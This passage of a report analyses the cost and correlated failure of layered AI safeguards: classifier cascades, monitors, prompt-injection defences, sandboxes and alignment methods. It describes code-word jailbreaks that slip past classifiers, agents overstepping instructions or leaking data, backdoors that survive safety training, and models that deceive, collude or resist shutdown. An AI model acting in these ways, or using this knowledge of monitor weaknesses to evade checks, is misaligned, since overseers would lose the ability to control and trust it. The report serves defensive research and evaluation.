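| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first improvement addressed attacks that made the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which look innocent to a classifier that reads only the answer. Having the classifier read the request and the answer together cost 50% more and roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities. Later designs cut the cost more than fortyfold with no apparent loss of robustness. Most of the progress therefore came from better designs, which made each level of robustness less expensive, and the next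 dollar may have been best spent on a researcher's salary. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report what that research cost.

The evidence for the savings is much stronger than the evidence for the last gain in robustness. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is not real evidence of improvement. The bounty terms and questions also changed between some of the tests.

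Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the same classifier would be guarding a model that needs less computing power. The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the system ran in the background without blocking anything.

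### Why a cascade changes the cost curve

The final system first scores every exchange with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a costlier second stage, where a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores it and the system decides by a weighted average of the two scores.

If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost is

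c₁ + f × c₂

The earlier two-stage cascade used about 0.43 times as much compute as running the Haiku classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved little. The probe nearly eliminates the first stage's compute. For an open model that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use as an illustration, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. With first-stage compute close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055 on the same scale. This is an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute, which matches the reduction they report.

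Doubling the cost of a classifier that runs on all traffic adds 1 unit to the total cost, but doubling the cost of the second stage, which runs only on suspicious traffic, adds 0.055. For the price of running one classifier on all traffic, a developer could run one that is 18 times as expensive on the suspicious part.

The cascade also frustrates users less, because escalating a request doesn't mean refusing it. The probe escalated about 110 exchanges for every one that the system flagged for refusal. If the system had refused every exchange the probe escalated, it would have refused more than 5% of requests.

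The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. An updated second-stage classifier would have cut the cost threefold on its own, so the cascade accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.8.

A cascade's miss rate also can't fall below that of its first stage. If the probe misses 2% of harmful cases, the system misses at least 2%, however good the second stage is. Lowering the probe's threshold reduces this minimum but sends more traffic to the second stage. At some point it makes more sense to spend the money on a different layer.

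Requiring a second stage to confirm an alarm can also let more harm through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast filter passes or flags each action, and a slower check reasons about the flagged ones. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. But it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data. There were only 52 real cases, so the 17% could easily be off by ten percentage points, but misses rose on both sets.

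### How cheap a monitor can be

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared how well monitors with different running costs spotted requests for help with biological weapons. They trained separate classifiers that cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model, and also tried two ways of reusing the model's own computations.

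A probe that tracked a running average of its scores performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers, at an assumed cost of 0.1%. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer did slightly better than the 25% classifier, at an assumed cost of 4.25%. Both costs are illustrative because publishing the true figures would reveal confidential details of the model.

Either method also worked as the first stage of a cascade, which cost less than a tenth as much as running the largest classifier on everything and performed nearly as well. Which one is better depends on the budget. If total overhead has to stay under 5%, the probe is the better first stage despite being the weaker detector, because it leaves enough money to escalate 4.9% of traffic, compared with only about 0.75% for the retrained layer.

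None of these monitors faced an attacker trying to beat it. The human attacks in the test set targeted other classifiers, on other models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade may be especially vulnerable, since an attacker who fools the weak first stage avoids the strong one.

Google DeepMind found a similar result for cyberattack requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Probes with low running costs can still be expensive to train. Training them directly on long inputs cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones, with similar results, so the researchers designed probes that could learn from short inputs. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

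OpenAI's new monitoring is also a cascade, but its compute overhead is about 20%, and the company will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If its detectors use as little compute as Anthropic's probe, the automated investigators must account for nearly all of that overhead. The gap between 1% and 20% is weak evidence of which company is more efficient, because Anthropic's classifiers look for one family of weapons-related content in conversations, while OpenAI's system investigates what agents do during its riskiest work.

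### Paying in attention and usefulness

Human review has unusually poor returns at scale. In a study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each extra request therefore made review of later ones less effective, so a developer might improve human review by sending reviewers fewer requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

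The same report includes a rare before-and-after measurement of the effect of extra work on a safeguard. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automated check during a two-week pilot, and Anthropic then strengthened the check. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, a relative reduction of about 40%. Anthropic does not say how much engineering time this took.

Safeguards can also make an agent less useful. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences for agents that read material containing hidden malicious instructions. These are some of their results for GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The figures for CaMeL, which restricts the agent with a special program interpreter, were previously published, and the researchers could not fully reproduce them.

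| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeat the user's request | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| Limit the available tools | 73.1% | 6.8% |
| Separate attack detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| Clean what tools return | 74.1% | 0% |
| Clean what tools return and what the agent sends | 58.4% | 0% |

Repeating the user's request halved the attacks with no visible loss of usefulness. The detector did worse than limiting the tools on both measures, so on this evidence no budget would justify choosing it instead. Cleaning the tools' output stopped every attack but lowered usefulness by about 9 points, not much more than the margins of error. Adding a second filter to clean what the agent sends lowered usefulness by another 16 points and had no successful attacks left to stop. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the zeros as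 a sign that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, and the second filter might help against stronger ones.

### Containment and alignment

Researchers have measured how much containment slows agents down, but not its benefit. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, put an agent and its supervising software in separate virtual machines, isolated by hardware, so that an agent that takes over its own machine still cannot change the rules or the logs. Local computing time rose by 33%, but the average task took only 7% longer (91.4 seconds instead of 85.7) because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. A tamper-proof record of the agent's actions added another 4%. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports a similar pattern with gVisor, a widely used sandbox. File reads slowed by 20% to 40%, but each new network connection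 took only 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond.

Sandboxes take so little machine time that the work of setting them up and maintaining them is probably what deters users. *SideKernel* (2026) cites anecdotal evidence that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox. Anthropic's account of auto mode calls the sandbox in its own coding agent safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. The main burdens of OpenAI's stricter research environments were also engineering work and delay. None of these sources estimates how much a given amount of that work lowers the chance of harm.

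For alignment measures, by contrast, there is some evidence of benefits but hardly any of costs. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test several agents ten times on each of 72 scenarios containing hidden malicious instructions. With no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding each company's automated check lowered these rates to zero and 5.8%. The check added little to the Claude models because they already resisted almost all the attacks, so good alignment training can greatly reduce the value of a constraint measure, at least against attacks like these. There are no public figures for what that training cost, or for the cost of the training that made Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing jailbreaks.

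A developer trains a model to be safe and capable in overlapping runs, so any split of the training cost between the two is somewhat arbitrary. Training has a large upfront cost but adds little to the cost of each request, while a classifier costs something every time it runs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues left training-based defences out of their comparison, partly because these need considerable resources.

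There appear to be no public figures from 2025 or 2026 for risk reduction per unit of spending on either alignment or containment. The benefits are uncertain even before considering costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

A developer can still use the equal-proportion condition without knowing the whole curve, because the condition depends only on what the next unit of spending would achieve. Suppose a trial shows that another month of safety training would cut the model's miss probability from 8% to 6%, and that the same money would cut a classifier's from 20% to 16%. The training removes fewer percentage points, but it cuts the model's miss probability by 25%, compared with 20% for the classifier, so it is the better purchase if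 the two layers fail independently. If they don't, the developer has to run the trial on the whole set of safeguards and compare the joint miss probabilities.

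## How shared causes make safeguards fail together

The usual measure of how far two layers' failures overlap is the miss correlation, φ. A developer runs both layers on the same harmful cases, records each result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the layers miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Then

joint miss probability = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

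The first term is the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently, and the second is the extra risk from overlap. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and φ is 0.4, together they miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%, instead of 1%. The second layer is still worth having, since it stops more than half of what gets past the first.

Small correlations matter more when the layers are good:

| Miss correlation (φ) | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
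|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss probability of the mediocre pair, but multiplies that of the good pair by eleven.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out two limits of the formula. It holds only when both layers judge the same input, and in a real stack an early layer may rewrite the prompt before a later one reads it. Also, φ cannot reach 1 unless the two layers miss the same share of cases. Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses 20%, including everything the first one misses. The weaker layer adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.20, which most people would call a weak correlation. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* therefore gives φ alongside the highest value it could have taken, √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller miss probability and p₂ the larger.

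φ measures overlap without explaining it. Layers may fail together because they share something that can break, or because some cases are hard for all of them. A developer who wants to add more layers needs to know which.

### Shared causes and the floor they set

A shared cause is one event or condition that defeats several safeguards at once. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) considers AI agents that audit other AI agents. An auditor and the agent it audits may share a model family, training data, tools, guardrails or a hosting service. For example, a hidden instruction that hijacks an agent will tend to fool a monitor built on the same model. Even a simple hand-written checker can share a weakness with the agent if both read records through the same software. If that software cuts off long files, neither will receive the end of them.

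In the standard model of such failures, a shared cause defeats every layer with probability γ. The rest of the time, each layer misses independently with probability q. One layer therefore misses with probability γ + (1 − γ)q, and for k layers

joint miss probability = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding layers shrinks qᵏ towards zero but doesn't change γ, so the joint miss probability can never fall below γ. The pair with φ = 0.4 fits this model if γ is about 4.3% and q is 6%. One layer then misses 10% of cases, two together miss 4.6%, and three miss 4.28%. Adding seven more layers only reduces this to 4.26%.

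The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes. Here it is γ divided by the layer's miss probability, or about 43%. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what several beta factors would mean for reviewers that each miss 10% of faults. The first row of the table adds the case of independence.

| Beta factor | Share of the first reviewer's misses that a second one catches | Lowest joint miss probability with any number of reviewers |
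|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.46 | 50.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.70 | 29.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.90 | 9.9% | 9.0% |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on real safeguards. The 0.05 is the top of the range that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, expects for electronic equipment of diverse design. Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred the 0.46 from a panel of AI judges and chose 0.70 and 0.90 to represent reviewers that share more with the system under review.

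If two layers share several components, each of which can cause a joint failure, then γ = 1 − ∏(1 − γc), where γc is the probability that component c causes one. Suppose the layers share a model that causes both to fail on 2% of cases, and a tool and a host that each do so on 1%. Then γ is about 4%, and moving one layer to an unrelated model would halve it. The formula assumes that the components fail independently, and it overstates γ if two of them fail through the same mechanism.

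One layer that shares no causes of failure with the first can be better than any number of similar layers. This happens whenever p₁ × p₂ is less than γ. In the running example, p₁ × p₂ is 1% and γ is 4.3%. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a developer probably can't buy full independence. But in their model, a single reviewer from a different vendor, with a beta factor of 0.46, does better than an unlimited number of reviewers with beta factors of 0.70 or 0.90.

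Even a rare shared cause can account for most joint failures. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, applies the same formula to two protective barriers. If each barrier fails independently 1% of the time, a shared cause with a probability of 0.1% accounts for about nine in ten of their joint failures.

### Where engineers get the beta factor

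Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor in 1974 for nuclear plants. In the original version, a component has a single failure rate, and β is the fraction of its failures that come from a common cause. If a pump fails once in 10,000 hours on average and β is 0.1, then under the model it fails alone about once in 11,000 hours and together with its backups once in 100,000 hours.

Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (2023), found 20 versions of the model and two main ways of estimating β. Industries with long operating records, above all nuclear power, can count how many past failures had a common cause. Without such records, experts score a system's defences against a checklist. One method scores eight factors, including the similarity of the components, the distance between them, the complexity of the system and the training of its staff.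 Companies often start with the checklist in IEC 61508 and later switch to their own data. They hope better estimates will save money by reducing the number of safety requirements, which also gives them a reason to prefer a low β.

AI developers don't yet have the records or an established checklist. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a rough scale from 0, where the reviewer shares its model, prompts, tools and hosting with the system it reviews, to 3, where the two share no learned component and the reviewer gets its data by a separate route. If a supplier won't disclose what its system is built on, the grade can't exceed 1. They say that nobody can currently estimate the γ of each shared component, so the scale can rank arrangements but can't provide a number for a budget calculation.

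A common rule of thumb in hardware is that shared causes account for about a tenth of all failures (β = 0.1). Jones (2025) uses it in a NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, to argue that more than two or three identical units usually add little. If one unit fails 1% of the time and β is 0.1, two units fail together 0.108% of the time and three units 0.1001%. The second unit cuts the failure rate about ninefold, and the third cuts it by only about another 7%. Beyond that point, reducing shared causes makes more sense than adding units. Jones suggests using different technologies and manufacturers, separating and shielding subsystems, and avoiding shared power, control or location.

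The original model works well for pairs but is too pessimistic for larger groups, according to Govardhan Rao and colleagues. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component, but a real one may disable only two out of four. Later versions have separate parameters for failures of different sizes. Models of AI safeguards presumably need these parameters too, since a trick that gets past every classifier built on a language model may still leave a sandbox intact.

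### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together without sharing any part. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed the theory for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. The important quantity is the difficulty of a case, θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on case x. For any particular case, two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, this becomes

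joint failure probability = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 80% of harmful prompts are easy to spot and each safeguard misses 2% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each safeguard misses 42%. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. Two safeguards both miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. A prompt that one safeguard misses is probably a hard one, so the next safeguard is more likely to miss it too.

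The correlation in this example comes from mixing easy and hard prompts. Overall φ is 0.28, but on the hard prompts alone the layers miss independently, so φ is 0. The measured φ therefore depends on the test set as well as the safeguards, and a developer could change it by adding many easy cases.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a more extreme example. The same 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail, but on the remaining 1% the chance of failure ranges from 10% to 70%. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on about 3 inputs in 100,000, but they both fail on 370. Highly reliable software might well look like this, because its few remaining failures are likely to fall on the same difficult inputs.

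### Telling the two apart

The shared-cause model is an extreme form of the difficulty model, in which every layer is certain to miss the same fraction γ of cases and all other cases are equally easy. With milder differences in difficulty, the combined miss rate has no floor. In the example with easy and hard prompts, three layers together miss 1.5% of cases, and ten miss about 0.003%.

Testing layers in pairs can't show whether their failures fit a pure shared-cause model or one in which faults vary smoothly in difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the two models for reviewers that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between any two.

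| Number of reviewers | All miss, with a shared cause | All miss, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The models agree exactly for one and two reviewers, so a developer has to test at least three together to tell them apart. Even then, in a test with 1,000 faults, the two models would give about 46 and 32 joint misses. Smaller floors are even harder to detect. A mixed model with a floor of 1% gives a joint miss rate of 3.33% for three reviewers, which is barely distinguishable from the rate with no floor.

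When a developer knows only the layers' miss probability and pairwise correlation, the γ from the shared-cause model is the highest floor consistent with those numbers. It is a sensible worst case for a group of similar layers, but the true floor could be anywhere between zero and γ.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked 27 students to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University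 of California, Irvine, not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out the same faults everywhere.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and checked the results against those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened on 1,255 tests. At least three programs failed on more than half of those, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject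 independence with 99% confidence.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which an earlier project had already tested. Programs from one university also shared failures with programs from the other.

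The geometry fault shows how φ can understate an overlap. It caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If the programs had had no other failures, φ would have been only 0.40.

Proponents of N-version programming criticised the work, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Littlewood and colleagues recount that groups of three programs that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

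Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found a similar pattern. They gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. The agents wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting still greatly reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

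Changing the programming language did very little to prevent joint failures. Shape of Code counted 426 joint failures within Pascal, 424 within Python and 424 within Rust. Since there were only 429 in total, nearly all of them must have occurred on the same tests in each language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a new programming language doesn't clarify. The equivalent for AI safeguards may be a policy that describes the forbidden content badly. Two classifiers trained on that policy could share its mistakes however different their designs are.

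### Designs with different weaknesses

Some differences do help. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the difficulty model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so a case can be hard for method A and easy for method B. For one program from each,

joint failure probability = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

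Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all harmful prompts hide their meaning in code words and the other half are spread over a long conversation. Layer A misses 18% of the code-word prompts and 2% of the long conversations, and layer B has the reverse rates. Each misses 10% overall. Together they miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of each kind, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Two layers that both had A's miss rates would together miss at least 1.64%.

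Which cases the layers miss can matter more than how many each one misses. Suppose A and B were each somewhat worse, with A missing 22% of one kind and 2% of the other, and B the reverse. Each would then miss 12% overall, but both would miss the same case only 0.44% of the time, about a quarter of the rate for the two better layers that share a weakness. However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second method may be very different from the first but so unreliable that using the first method twice would be safer.

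Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that the same reasoning works for hardware, so hardware components could also, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and colleagues don't think anyone could justify assuming this for a real system. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlations from experimental data and found a positive one in Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors.

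Diversity is still useful when the correlation is positive. If the methods are equally good on average, two different ones should do better than the same one used twice. When there are more layers than methods, and all else is equal, the best allocation spreads the layers as evenly as possible. For example, five layers using three methods would be split two, two and one instead of three, one and one. These results apply when any single layer can stop the harm. If two out of three layers must agree before the system blocks something, using different methods can make the system worse.

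Littlewood and colleagues also note that people seldom know in advance where each method is strong. AI developers may have an advantage, since running two classifiers on thousands of labelled prompts costs much less than commissioning 27 programs. The results will hold only for prompts like those tested.

### How many layers a stack is worth

People often summarise overlap among safeguards by saying that ten layers are "really worth" two or three. There are two ways to calculate such a number, and they measure different things.

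The effective number of votes comes from survey statistics and applies to averages. Suppose several AI judges each decide whether an answer is harmful, and the developer uses the share that say yes. Averaging cancels some of the judges' errors, but it cancels fewer if they tend to make the same ones. An average of n judges with correlation φ between each pair is as noisy as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

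independent judges. At φ = 0.4, ten judges are worth 2.2 votes. However many the developer adds, they can never be worth more than 1/φ, or 2.5.

But in a stack where any layer can block, harm gets through only if all of them miss, so the noise in an average is beside the point. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* proposes a measure for this case, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

ln(joint miss probability) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss probabilities)

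This score is the number of independent layers, each of the real stack's typical quality, that would let through as much harm as the real stack does. Two independent layers that each miss 10% score 2. If their misses are instead correlated at φ = 0.4, both layers miss 4.6% and the score falls to 1.34. The pair with opposite weaknesses scores 2.44 because it lets through less harm than two independent layers would.

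The effective number of votes can be badly misleading about a stack. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's comparison of shared causes and varying difficulty, nine reviewers count as two votes under either model, because the formula depends only on the number of reviewers and the correlation between pairs. But if any reviewer can block, the nine count as 1.33 layers with a shared cause and 2.03 with varying difficulty, and five times as much harm gets through with the shared cause.

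When layers differ in quality, the multiplication-equivalent number is above 1 even if their misses overlap completely. For example, a pair that misses 1% and 20% of cases scores 1.48 when the weaker layer catches nothing the stronger one misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* therefore gives the lowest possible score next to the actual one. The measure also doesn't reflect accuracy, so two layers that each miss 90% of cases score a perfect 2 if they miss independently. To find out how safe the stack is, the developer still has to look at the joint miss probability.

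A good stack may have no joint misses in a test, in which case the formula gives only a lower bound. If three layers each miss 10% of cases and none of 500 harmful cases gets past all three, the true joint miss probability could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The stack is then equivalent to at least 2.2 independent layers, but the developer would need a larger test to find out whether it is equivalent to three.

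## Failure conditions shared by alignment methods

A developer can run two classifiers on the same prompts and count how often both miss. Alignment methods are harder to compare this way because some of the most important failures may appear only in models more capable than today's. Dung and Mai instead compare seven methods by argument. For each pairing of a method with one of seven conditions, they ask whether the condition would leave a non-negligible chance that the method fails to provide safety.

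### The methods and the conditions

Developers can add four of the methods to standard language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with judgements from another model, which follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor at the task. In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern.

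The other three methods would need larger changes. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, uses the combined result to train a stronger AI, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

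Alignment methods can fail under several conditions. Developers may be unwilling or unable to accept a method's safety tax, which is the added expense or lost performance from using it. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may become deceptively aligned early in training, pretending to share human goals until they can safely stop. AI systems that train or monitor one another may collude. A model may develop emergent misalignment, as when models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave in many unrelated areas. Judging a task may be hardly easier than doing it, which undermines methods that rely on feedback. A model may also generalise dangerously from its alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations like those in its training.

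In the table, "fails" means the condition could defeat the method, and "holds" means Dung and Mai do not consider the condition a problem for that method.

| Method | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-judge tasks | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
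| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

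The feedback methods fail in many columns because they rely on a rater to judge the model's work. If a highly capable model makes a statement that no human can check, human raters cannot reward it for being true. An AI rater might be able to, but nobody has shown that RLAIF works when the rater is much weaker than the model in training, so a sudden jump in capability between model generations could make it fail. A deceptive model could also give the raters what they want during training and behave differently afterwards.

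Debate should expose a deceptive model, because the opposing model gains by pointing out the deception. This expectation rests on formal results in which honest strategies win under idealised assumptions. But debate needs a human judge, and Dung and Mai doubt that people could follow an argument between systems far more capable than they are, any more than gorillas could judge a debate between humans.

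Representation engineering does not require anyone to judge a model's outputs. It could probably also suppress emergent misalignment, which researchers traced to internal patterns associated with "evil" personas. But developers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, and by then a deceptive model might be able to evade it.

### What each method adds to the others

A developer with a limited budget can compare sets of methods by the failure conditions they cover, meaning those under which at least one method in the set still works. RLHF covers the safety tax and collusion. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail under every condition where RLHF fails, and also under collusion, so adding them to RLHF covers nothing new and leaves the other five conditions uncovered. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process and reliance on feedback that the three methods share, and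 consider it very risky to depend on them alone.

Standard alignment methods failed together in an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). RLHF, training on examples of good answers, and adversarial training could all leave a "backdoor" in place, so that a model still misbehaved whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger.

Debate looks about as weak as RLHF, with five failures each. But debate holds under early deception, where representation engineering fails, and representation engineering holds under most of the conditions where debate fails. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both fail. RLHF would add nothing to representation engineering, since both hold under collusion and neither has a prohibitive tax. So a developer already using representation engineering would gain more from adding debate than from adding RLHF.

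Scientist AI is the only method that holds under dangerous generalisation. Combined with representation engineering, it would cover every column.

Dung and Mai want more research on both Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Both methods have high safety taxes, so a private company that adopted them would risk falling behind its rivals. Dung and Mai therefore think publicly funded projects may be better placed to do the work. They consider Scientist AI more tractable because it does not need people to annotate tasks and has no obvious limit on performance. They recommend that the leading AI companies work out how to include debate in ordinary training, then add representation engineering. They also give high priority to research on how models generalise from alignment training, and call for political action to make developers more willing and able to accept safety taxes.

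Some of the research would be useful only if conditions changed. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, it would help to already have a training method that makes this less likely. A developer who considered only what each method adds today would never fund such research.

### How far the table can guide spending

The safety tax is a cost to count against the budget, like the price of every other safeguard, so it does not belong in a calculation of coverage. A company that cannot afford Scientist AI goes without its protection, even if the company also has a cheap method such as RLHF. Without the safety tax column, RLHF covers only collusion, and only because it involves no second AI to collude with, while RLAIF and weak-to-strong training cover none of the failure conditions.

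Methods with the same weakness might still add some protection when used together. The table doesn't give probabilities, so "fails" could mean a 5% or a 95% chance of failure, and it doesn't show how often these methods would fail together. The three feedback methods have so much in common that their failures are probably strongly correlated, but this is a guess. A condition is a shared cause in the strict sense only if it is certain to defeat every method.

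The table also treats the conditions one at a time, but several could occur at once. Collusion defeats debate and early deception defeats representation engineering, so models that both deceive and collude could get past both methods. A model capable enough to deceive its developers may well be able to collude with other models, so the two conditions could occur together much more often than if they were independent. Early deception combined with a capability jump, emergent misalignment or hard-to-judge tasks would also defeat both methods.

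Some entries conflict with the text around them. The mismatches were already present in Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint, and the 2026 conference version keeps them:

- The table marks Scientist AI as "unclear" on capability jumps, but the text concludes that it fails. Goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone misuse it.
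- Representation engineering fails under dangerous generalisation in the table and in the section on that method. A later passage lists early deception as its weakness and exempts it from dangerous generalisation.
- Iterated amplification holds under early deception and collusion in the table, but the text warns that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

The main conclusions hold on the less favourable reading of each entry. Debate and representation engineering together still leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered, and Scientist AI with representation engineering still covers everything except the tax. The largest change is to iterated amplification, whose failures rise from two to four, so it is hard to count it among the methods with the fewest. Representation engineering has only two and costs far less.

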